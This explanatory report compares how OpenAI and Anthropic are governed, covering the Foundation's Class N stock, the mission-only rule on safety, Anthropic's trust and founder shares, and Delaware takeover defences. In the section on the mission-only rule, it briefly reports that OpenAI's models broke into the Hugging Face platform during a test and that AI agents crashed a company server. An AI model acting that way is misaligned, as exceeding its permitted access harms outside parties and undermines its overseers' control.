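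Under this wording, other classes could vote for directors without affecting the result. Class B stock probably has such a vote. The California agreement restricts new stock that can vote for directors but exempts Class B, and the exemption would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote. The agreement does not define Class B or mention Class A, so it does not show what else holders of those classes can vote on.

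The word "sole" does not appear in the part of the agreement about removing directors. Delaware News (2025), announcing the terms Delaware's attorney general had secured, made the same distinction between appointing and removing directors. Some accounts missed it, including Obsolete, which reported that the nonprofit would have sole authority over both. OpenAI says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is correct but omits that other stockholders can also remove some of them.

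According to Fried and Reiter, the certificate lets stockholders other than the Foundation remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, with two-thirds of the votes attached to their shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the same clause as requiring two-thirds of all stockholders' votes, and says the Foundation's own shares make removal harder. If the Foundation holds 26 of 100 shares, removal takes 50 votes under Fried and Reiter's description and 67 under the *Statement*'s. Fried and Reiter's description is more specific and probably correct.

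Without this clause, only the Foundation could have removed directors without cause. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors will use the clause against directors who seem too focused on the mission. Fried and Reiter think it has "little bite", because two-thirds is a high threshold and the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats. On a board of nine, investors could remove three directors a year, but they could not choose the replacements. The threat of removal could still make individual directors more reluctant to oppose investors.

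### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the California agreement requires OpenAI Group to get its written approval before it does any of the following:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
- amends the article of its certificate that states its public benefit;
- agrees to or completes a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in start-ups' charters usually includes a merger that costs the existing stockholders their control;
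- issues more Class N stock;
- creates or issues other stock that can vote for directors, except that it may authorise more Class B stock and may issue Class B stock as part of an acquisition;
- changes its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

The last item is broader than Delaware's default protection, which gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that harm that class but not on mergers or bylaw changes.

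The exception for Class B looks like a weakness because OpenAI Group could use it to give large blocks of votes to the owners of companies it buys. Those votes could not decide an election, since the Class N share always carries a majority, but they might count towards the two-thirds needed to remove directors.

Many important decisions are not on the list. OpenAI Group does not need the Foundation's written approval to hire a chief executive, set a budget or issue new shares that carry no vote for directors, and investors do not need it to sell their ordinary shares to one another. The Foundation influences most of these matters by choosing the board. Its Safety and Security Committee has a separate contractual right to approve actions that affect safety.

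### The mission-only rule

In most decisions, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC). On "safety and security issues", however, Article III of the certificate requires them to "solely consider the Mission", and not the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work better than people) benefits all of humanity.

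Suppose OpenAI Group could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, before its testers have finished checking whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A director of an ordinary PBC could decide that $2 billion justified a small risk. A director of OpenAI Group is not allowed to consider the money, but could still vote for the early release for another reason, such as a belief that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. A breach of this rule would be hard to prove, because directors can often present a commercial aim as part of the mission.

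Article III also protects directors who follow the rule. According to Fried and Reiter, directors who comply satisfy their fiduciary duties and are not liable for complying or for helping others comply. An investor who lost money from a delay could not win a lawsuit by showing that the board ignored profit. The rule may therefore protect cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones.

The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The California agreement includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and decisions by OpenAI Group's board on the same matters. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply often, since many AI projects raise safety questions. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. By September 2026,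 OpenAI had not publicly explained what it considers a safety or security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

The same update calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, mainly because of an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, three days after AI agents crashed one of its servers. These decisions look careless in hindsight, but the rule governs what directors take into account, and there is no public evidence that the board made these decisions or that anyone put profit first.

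### What a buyer with 60% of the shares could do

Suppose OpenAI Group has 100 ordinary shares, each with one vote on the matters that ordinary stockholders decide. If they are divided as they were in October 2025, the Foundation has 26, Microsoft has 27, and employees and other investors have 47. If a buyer acquires 60 shares and the Foundation does not sell, at least 13 must come from Microsoft.

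The buyer first tries to elect its own directors. It fails, even if it owns all 100 ordinary shares, because the Class N share carries a majority of the votes in that election.

The buyer then tries to remove the directors it dislikes. On Fried and Reiter's reading of the certificate, it can, because it holds 60 of the 74 shares the Foundation doesn't own, or 81%. It can remove a third of the board, wait for the 12-month limit to pass and do it again. On Not For Private Gain's reading, 60 votes out of 100 are not enough, and the buyer needs seven more. On both readings, the Foundation appoints the replacements.

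Next, the buyer proposes to merge OpenAI Group into a company it already owns. Under Delaware law, the board, which the Foundation chose, must approve the merger agreement before stockholders vote on it. Even if the directors approved, OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's written approval for a merger that changed control or harmed the Class N stock.

Only the board can propose an amendment to the certificate, and the Foundation can veto any amendment that changes the public benefit or disproportionately harms its special stock.

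Finally, the buyer could ask for new voting stock. Stockholders cannot issue shares, so the buyer would again need the board's help. The board would need the Foundation's approval to create a new class that could vote for directors. It could issue Class B stock to the buyer without that approval if OpenAI Group were acquiring one of the buyer's businesses, but the Class N share would still outvote the new stock.

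The buyer would have more success blocking the Foundation's plans. By default, a merger or charter amendment needs the board's support and a majority of the stockholders' votes, and Fried and Reiter describe the Class N majority as applying to elections of directors. With 60 votes, the buyer could probably stop OpenAI Group from merging with another developer or creating more shares to raise money. It could then offer its cooperation in return for concessions, which might include a say over the board.

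### The 26% stake and the warrant

The Foundation's ordinary shares are separate from its Class N stock. In October 2025, those ordinary shares were worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, or $5 billion for each of the 100 shares in the example.

If OpenAI Group sold 73 new shares to other investors, the Foundation would own 26 of 173 shares, or 15%. It would receive 15 cents of every dollar paid to stockholders instead of 26. But its shares could keep their value. If the new shares sold for $5 billion each, the company would raise $365 billion and the Foundation's 26 shares would still be worth $130 billion.

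The Foundation would have less weight in ordinary votes, such as those on mergers. Whether removing directors would become easier again depends on the wording of the certificate. If removal requires two-thirds of the shares the Foundation does not hold, nothing changes. If it requires two-thirds of all shares, the proportion of outside investors who would have to agree falls from 90% to 78%.

A smaller stake would not change the Foundation's power to appoint every director, the six approvals or the mission-only rule, because none of them depends on the stake's size. It might even make the Foundation more willing to use its powers. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation's directors have some reason to care about profit, because they can give the money it receives to causes they favour. With 15% of the company, the Foundation would give up less money by stopping a lucrative product.

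A fall to 15% would take far more than an ordinary funding round. In December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would fall to about 25.6%. The stake could fall further under OpenAI's suggestion that several AI companies give the Trump administration 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained where its own 5% would come from. If OpenAI issued new shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave up the full 5% from its own holding, its stake would fall to 21%.

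The Foundation could also gain shares through its warrant, receiving more the further OpenAI Group's share price is above the tenfold target after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this could be, but The Information, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might be better off with caution. The 26% stake already does this to some extent, but the warrant strengthens the incentive because it pays nothing for moderate growth and a great deal for very fast growth.

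### How the Foundation could give up control

Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and investors cannot force it to. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove that company's trustees from power, but OpenAI's certificate has no equivalent term.

The Foundation's directors could decide to give up control without a vote of stockholders, employees or the public. If the Foundation's bylaws follow Delaware's default rules, a simple majority of the directors at a meeting is enough. The directors would have to act in the interests of the mission and give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in the stock's rights. Most of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls, so largely the same people would run the company and decide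 whether the Foundation gives up control of it.

The Foundation has the right to appoint directors and its six approval rights only while it holds the Class N stock, so it would lose them all if it gave up the stock. The mission-only rule would stay in the certificate at first, but the Foundation could no longer veto changes to that article, and a board chosen by investors could ask stockholders to vote to remove the rule.

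A bidder might try to buy the Class N share instead of asking the Foundation to give it up. This might achieve nothing, because both the California agreement and Fried and Reiter's account of the certificate tie the share's powers to the Foundation holding it. The bidder could still pay the Foundation to surrender the share and then use its ordinary shares to elect a board. Musk's 2025 bid also depended on the consent of the nonprofit's directors, and it would face much the same obstacle today.

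### Would the rights survive a listing?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It had not decided on the timing. In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that the listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The current target is the first half of 2027.

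The Foundation's rights last for as long as it holds the Class N stock. Nothing in the California agreement ends them when OpenAI Group lists, and a listing does not by itself take the stock away. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

OpenAI could still change the rights if it lists its shares. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public, partly because investors' preferred stock normally turns into common stock then. The Foundation would have to approve any version that disproportionately harmed its Class N stock, so the rights would probably be lost or weakened only with its consent. Investment banks or large investors might ask for that consent as a condition of the sale. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any written approvals it gives for the listing.

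The final prospectus will have to describe the voting rights of each class of stock, so it should show whether the Foundation keeps its powers. It should also show whether the committee will keep its right to approve safety decisions. That right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, so keeping the Class N stock would not by itself preserve it.

If the rights survive, a listing would make OpenAI Group's shares much easier to buy without making its board easier to replace. Investors might also find it harder to use their power to remove directors, because two-thirds of the outside votes may be spread over thousands of holders. In a private company, the largest investors can agree among themselves.

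### The old, proposed and final structures

The table compares OpenAI's structure from 2019 with its December 2024 plan and the October 2025 outcome. Most of the comparison comes from Not For Private Gain, and the last row applies the example of the 60% buyer.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board, directly | Stockholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | A board that the Foundation appoints |
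| Mission and profit | Mission first in all decisions | A balance at best | Mission only on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Decisions about AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond safety approvals and choosing the board |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
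| A buyer with 60% of the equity | Could not choose who ran the business | Could elect the whole board | Could elect nobody, but might remove a third of the directors each year |

The 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with almost no defence against a takeover. One motive for the plan was to raise money. *Obsolete* reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's role.

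Commentators disagree about how much the final version differs from the original. Fried and Reiter consider the two very similar because people investors did not choose still control the company and can put its mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain calls the change a significant downgrade. Under the old structure, the nonprofit ran the business directly, and the for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, as Not For Private Gain noted in its May 2025 letter.

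Both views can be right, because Fried and Reiter ask who holds power, while Not For Private Gain asks what those who hold it must do with it. The Foundation's directors are about as safe from investors as their predecessors were. But on matters other than safety and security, the directors of the business may now weigh the mission against profit, and the law would seldom let anyone challenge the balance they chose.

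The nonprofit also gave up its right under the profit caps to almost all of OpenAI's value if the company became extraordinarily valuable. Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. Its 26% stake would instead be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution. In less extreme cases, the exchange may have favoured the nonprofit, which previously had only a small equity stake and would have received nothing more until investors reached their caps.

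## Anthropic's trust, founder and employee shares

At Anthropic, too, people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. They are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust rather than a nonprofit corporation with a board. In most trusts, the trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them, but the trustees of a purpose trust pursue an aim instead. According to Morley and colleagues, this trust's aim matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

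The trust is the closest comparison with the OpenAI Foundation because both use a special class of stock to choose most or all of an AI developer's directors, and investors cannot take that power away by buying ordinary shares. The largest difference is that the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI Group and gains when the company does well, while the trust's stock earns nothing. Its trustees can therefore slow Anthropic down without costing the trust any money.

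### The trustees

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which would rule out owning Anthropic's shares. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees have filled later vacancies themselves. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that they choose new trustees by majority vote and must first notify the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many.

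Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. A founder therefore learns of each new trustee in advance. The trust's original terms also required the trustees to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, though not to follow their advice.

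Four of the five trustee positions were filled when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives their backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

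None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the S-1 lists it first among their fields of expertise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who only choose directors need less technical knowledge than people who approve models, but they still need enough to notice when their directors are handling safety badly.

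*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Unlike the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, they have no right to halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's board, not the trust. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

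The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources. Under the original terms, the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the company's charter of September 2026 also required it to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees cannot stop such an action themselves, but a warning gives them time to raise an objection with the directors they elected.

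### Four seats out of seven

The trust elects directors through a single share of Class T stock. It held 1,000 shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one without reducing the trust's rights. The number of directors the trust could elect rose in stages. One trigger for an increase in the 2023 charter was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charters. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

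Zinner reports that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

An empty seat has the same effect. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him, according to loops. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months he could decide any tied vote between the two groups. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

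### Five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. The transactions, including a private sale to business partners, came to nearly $120 billion by Zinner's count. The company now has five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

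| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
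| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry no general vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the whole board. Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic's Class N shares, and own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic had also put about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg.

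The founders' share is the newest part of the design. Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve it in September 2026 (The Information, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). A limited liability company, called the Founder LLC in the S-1, holds the share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

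By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own about 1.7 billion. If 847 million shares are 5% of the company, their combined stake is about a tenth of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without special stock, a stake that size would have given them limited influence once the company went public.

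Founders of other companies often keep control through shares with ten votes each, but they lose votes as they sell or donate those shares. If Anthropic had 10 billion voting shares and the founders' 1.68 billion carried ten votes each, the founders would start with 67% of the votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If the donated shares then carried one vote each, the founders' share of the vote would fall to 26%.

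The Class F share avoids this problem because its percentage is fixed. After giving away 80%, the founders would own about 2% of Anthropic and still hold 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say in how the share votes. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

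### What someone who bought every Class A share would control

The number of votes on the Class F share rises and falls with the number of Class A votes:

Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

With 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the 20.04 billion total votes. If Anthropic issued another 10 billion Class A shares and the buyer took them all, the Class F share would carry 20.08 billion votes and the buyer would still have 49.9%.

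Buying out Amazon and Google would not help an acquirer. Their Class N shares generally convert to Class A when either company sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer would gain votes, but the Class F share would gain slightly more.

In practice the founders would probably keep their own Class A shares. In the example these carry another 8.4% of the general vote, so the founders would have 58.5% and the buyer at most 41.5%. The buyer would get very little for it:

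- The buyer has no vote on the trust's four seats, because only the Class T share can fill them.
- The Class F share outvotes the buyer on the other three seats.
- The directors chosen by the trust can refuse to propose a merger or charter amendment, and the founders can vote one down.
- The founders also decide stockholder proposals, for example one asking Anthropic to publish more about its lobbying.

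Anthropic tells investors in its S-1, which Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

The buyer would keep a few legal rights, including the class veto over harmful charter amendments and the right to sue over the balance between profit and the public benefit. Such a suit requires holding $2 million of shares, which was about 22,500 shares at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November.

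### When founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too. Seven founders cannot split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure or a choice between more than two options.

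A deadlock among the founders would give outside investors more power. Suppose a buyer owns 6 billion of the 10 billion Class A shares. If the founders agree, the buyer has 30% of the general vote and loses. If they deadlock, the Class F votes split 60–40, like the Class A votes, and the buyer wins with 60% of the total. It could then elect three directors, though the trust's four would still outnumber them. A bidder might therefore gain more from a deadlock than from buying more shares.

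The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This sunset has no fixed date, so it could be decades away. The Class T share has no expiry.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders would elect the three directors that the trust does not choose. The board would also become staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, according to KSL. This slows down a bidder because only one group comes up for election each year. A bidder could not win a majority while the trust kept its four seats, so the staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also lost its power. With groups of two, two and three directors, a bidder would then need two annual elections to win four seats.

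Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission gains the Class T stock. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard because the balancing duty leaves directors so much freedom.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic has always allowed others to overrule the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. In the 2023 charter, there were two ways to reach the required majority, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*:

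- The founders could do it with the support of half of the Series A preferred stock, which belonged to early investors, and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock.
- Stockholders with 85% of the general voting power could do it, not counting the trust's own stock.

Under the second route, holders of 16% of the votes could protect the trust by refusing consent. The required majority was also meant to rise as the company's technology became more powerful.

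Those thresholds no longer apply. The charter of September 2026 had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust, according to loops. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. From this, loops concluded that any way of removing the trust's power without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

Since the listing, the power to overrule the trust has rested with Anthropic's founders and employees acting together, according to Mowshowitz. Providing this power is probably the main purpose of Class E stock, which carries no economic rights and can be voted only on limited matters. The founders cannot overrule the trust alone with their 50.1% of the general vote, because that vote does not cover the trust's seats.

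Mowshowitz's summary does not give the share of employees who would have to agree. If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the founders asked the staff to overrule the trust, the outcome could depend on that threshold. A popular chief executive would have a good chance of winning if a simple majority of Class E votes were enough, but if 90% were required, just over a tenth of the votes could uphold the trust's decision.

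Outsiders have had trouble checking such terms because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for years. As of 7 October 2026, it had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that may affect how the trust chooses directors. The trust has no duty to file public reports, as loops notes. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its S-1 later that month, according to Rijo, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement was one of them.

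### A second lock or a shift of power

The founders' share can be seen as a second safeguard for Anthropic's mission. If a bidder won over the trustees and the trust's directors approved a merger, the founders could still vote it down. The directors could also refuse to put a sale to a vote if the founders wanted one. Outside investors have no part in either decision, so a bidder could not take over the company just by offering a high price for Class A shares.

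The second safeguard is weaker if the founders and employees agree. Many employees own ordinary shares and would profit from a sale at a high price. The founders and staff could then overrule the trust and sell the company, or remove the trust for obstructing a product they wanted to release.

Critics can therefore see the same design as shifting power from trustees to founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish for an indefinite period, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

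The board seats only partly support this reading. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, preferred investors elected one and the trust elected four. The founders now decide three seats through their share and the trust still has four, so it was the investors who lost a seat.

The change in the override terms is better evidence of a shift. Under the 2023 charter, founders who wanted to overrule the trustees needed the support of large majorities of outside investors. They now need the support of their own employees, who are probably easier to persuade. The new design protects Anthropic's mission better against a hostile buyer or impatient stockholders, but the trust has become a weaker check on the founders, which matters most if they are wrong about safety.

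### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI has no special share for its founders or staff, and only the Foundation's own board can end the Foundation's control.

The two structures also differ in who can go to court. The Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can act if it neglects its purpose. For Anthropic's trust, Morley and colleagues mention the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough as possible enforcers. Both have more reason to object to too much caution from the trustees than to too little.

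| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | The trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders decide the other three seats and the general vote | The Foundation appoints the whole board |
| Who can end it | The founders and employees together, even if the trustees object | The Foundation's own directors, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general |
| Who outside can enforce it | Large, long-standing stockholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

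## Poison pills, staggered boards and how courts review them

Most companies have no special share that decides who sits on the board. If every share carries one vote, directors who want to keep the company independent need other defences, which mostly make a takeover slower or more expensive. A board can adopt some of them without stockholder approval. Because the directors may be protecting their own jobs, courts examine these defences more closely than ordinary business decisions.

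### What a poison pill does to a buyer

A poison pill attaches rights to every share. Once an unwanted buyer's stake reaches a set threshold, every shareholder except that buyer can use those rights.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a pill with a 15% threshold.

1. A buyer acquires 15 shares, worth $150 in total.
2. The owners of the other 85 shares buy one new share for each share they hold, at $5. The company takes in $425 and now has 185 shares.
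3. The company is worth $1,425 instead of $1,000, or about $7.70 a share.
4. The buyer's 15 shares are now 8.1% of the company and worth about $116.

The buyer has lost about $34 to the other owners and now needs 78 more shares for a majority, instead of 36.

Buyers can work this out in advance, so they almost always stop below the threshold. The board can cancel the rights at very little cost, so a bidder can either persuade the directors to do so or get new directors elected who will. A pill on its own therefore won't stop a bidder who can replace the board.

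### Twitter's pill

In April 2022 Elon Musk, who owned about 9% of Twitter, offered to buy the rest at $54.20 a share. The board adopted a pill the next day. It had a 15% threshold and would last only a year, as Frier reported in *Twitter adopts ‘poison pill’ defense to ward off hostile bid* (2022).

Using a right would have cost $210, according to the Associated Press' *Twitter says poison pill makes ‘coercive’ takeover difficult* (2022). As in most pills, that sum would have bought shares worth twice as much, or nearly eight shares at Musk's offer price. If every other stockholder had paid, a 15% stake would have shrunk to about 2%. The board could also have swapped each right for one free share, which would have cut the 15% stake to 8.1%.

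Musk never crossed the threshold. Less than two weeks after adopting the pill, the board unanimously accepted his offer (Morris, *Elon Musk reaches deal to buy Twitter*, 2022). The price was still $54.20 a share, 38% above the closing price on the last trading day before Musk disclosed his stake (Twitter, 2022).

The pill kept Musk from buying control on the open market and made him deal with the directors, but it neither raised the price nor prevented the sale. Directors who answer to investors will usually sell if the offer is high enough.

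### Staggered boards and other obstacles

A bidder blocked by a pill may try to elect directors who will cancel it. A staggered board slows this down. On a board of nine, a bidder that wins all three seats up for election in 2027 has to win again in 2028 to get a majority, and must keep its offer and financing in place for about a year in between. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders can normally remove members of a staggered board only for cause, so the bidder cannot simply have the other six directors voted out.

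Limits on meetings also cause delay. Delaware stockholders can call a special meeting only if the charter or bylaws let them, and a charter can stop them from acting by written consent without a meeting. The oil company Unocal let stockholders elect directors only at the annual meeting. Its court fight with a bidder ended in May 1985, days after that year's meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight* (1985). The bidder would have had to wait until 1986 for the next election.

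Supermajority votes are harder to win than they look, because the threshold is usually a percentage of all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. If a merger needs 67 of 100 shares and only 80 are voted, about 84% of the votes cast must be in favour.

A company can also restrict sales of its shares. Section 202 of the Delaware Code lets it require its own consent to a sale, claim the first chance to buy, or cap the stake that one person may hold. A new restriction binds existing shares only if their owners agreed to it or voted for it.

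Section 203 applies to a buyer who has already built up a large stake. Anyone who acquires 15% or more of a company's voting stock must wait three years before merging with the company or buying a large part of its assets. There are three main exceptions:

- The board approved the merger, or the purchase that took the buyer past 15%, beforehand.
- The purchase that took the buyer past 15% left it with at least 85% of the voting stock, not counting shares held by directors who are also officers and by some employee plans.
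- The board approves the merger afterwards, and so do the holders of two-thirds of the shares that the buyer does not own.

The buyer can vote its shares during the three years and may elect a new board. The wait matters most to a buyer who borrowed the purchase price and needs the company's assets to repay it. Section 203 covers companies with listed voting stock or more than 2,000 holders of record, and a company can opt out.

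### How Delaware's courts judge a defence

Delaware courts review directors' decisions under three standards, which Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls business judgment, enhanced scrutiny and entire fairness. Under the business judgment rule, a court accepts any rational decision by informed, disinterested directors. Under entire fairness, directors with a personal interest in a deal must prove that its price and process were fair. Courts usually apply enhanced scrutiny, the intermediate standard, to takeover defences.

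The test for enhanced scrutiny comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). T. Boone Pickens's company, Mesa, offered $54 a share in cash for enough Unocal shares to give it a majority, and planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky debt. Even stockholders who thought the price too low had a reason to sell quickly, to avoid being left with the debt. Unocal responded by offering to buy back some of its shares from everyone except Mesa, for $72 a share in its own debt.

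The court allowed this. It held that directors must have reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and that their response must be reasonable in relation to that threat. Later rulings added that a defence must not coerce stockholders or make it practically impossible for a bidder to succeed.

Five months later, the Delaware Supreme Court approved the poison pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985). The board of Household, a financial and retail group, had adopted one by 14 votes to two when nobody was bidding for the company. If a buyer triggered the pill and then merged with Household, the other stockholders could buy $200 of the buyer's stock for $100. John Moran, a director whose firm was Household's largest stockholder, sued and lost. The court reasoned that a challenger could still win a board election, and that the directors would have to justify the pill again if they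 kept it in place against a real bid.

In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors adopted a pill against a low bid from Pantry Pride, then agreed to sell the company to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, and gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted the pill but blocked the option because, once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for stockholders.

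The directors had partly wanted to protect Revlon's noteholders. The court said a board may consider such groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Miller (2023) argues that this settled the law, although eminent professors have disputed it for decades. A board with a mission to protect is therefore safer refusing every buyer than choosing a sympathetic one at a lower price. Ragazzo's *Unifying the Law of Hostile Takeovers* describes a wide gap between the rules for staying independent and those for selling.

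The *Airgas* case of 2011 shows how long a board can refuse a bid. Air Products offered $70 a share in cash for all of Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases. Airgas's directors thought the shares were worth at least $78. Air Products won three seats on the staggered board, but its own nominees then agreed that the price was too low. William Chandler, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, upheld the pill. He found that an inadequate price was a legitimate threat and that the defences did not make a takeover impossible, because Air Products could try to win a second election. Air Products withdrew instead, and another company later bought Airgas for $143 a share.

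Ten years later, the same court cancelled a pill that Williams, a pipeline company, had adopted after the pandemic drove down its share price. No one was bidding for the company at the time. The pill had an unusually low 5% threshold, and it treated investors who acted in parallel as one buyer even if they had no agreement. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, held that a general fear of activist investors did not justify a pill, and that this one was too restrictive even as protection against a buyer secretly building a stake.

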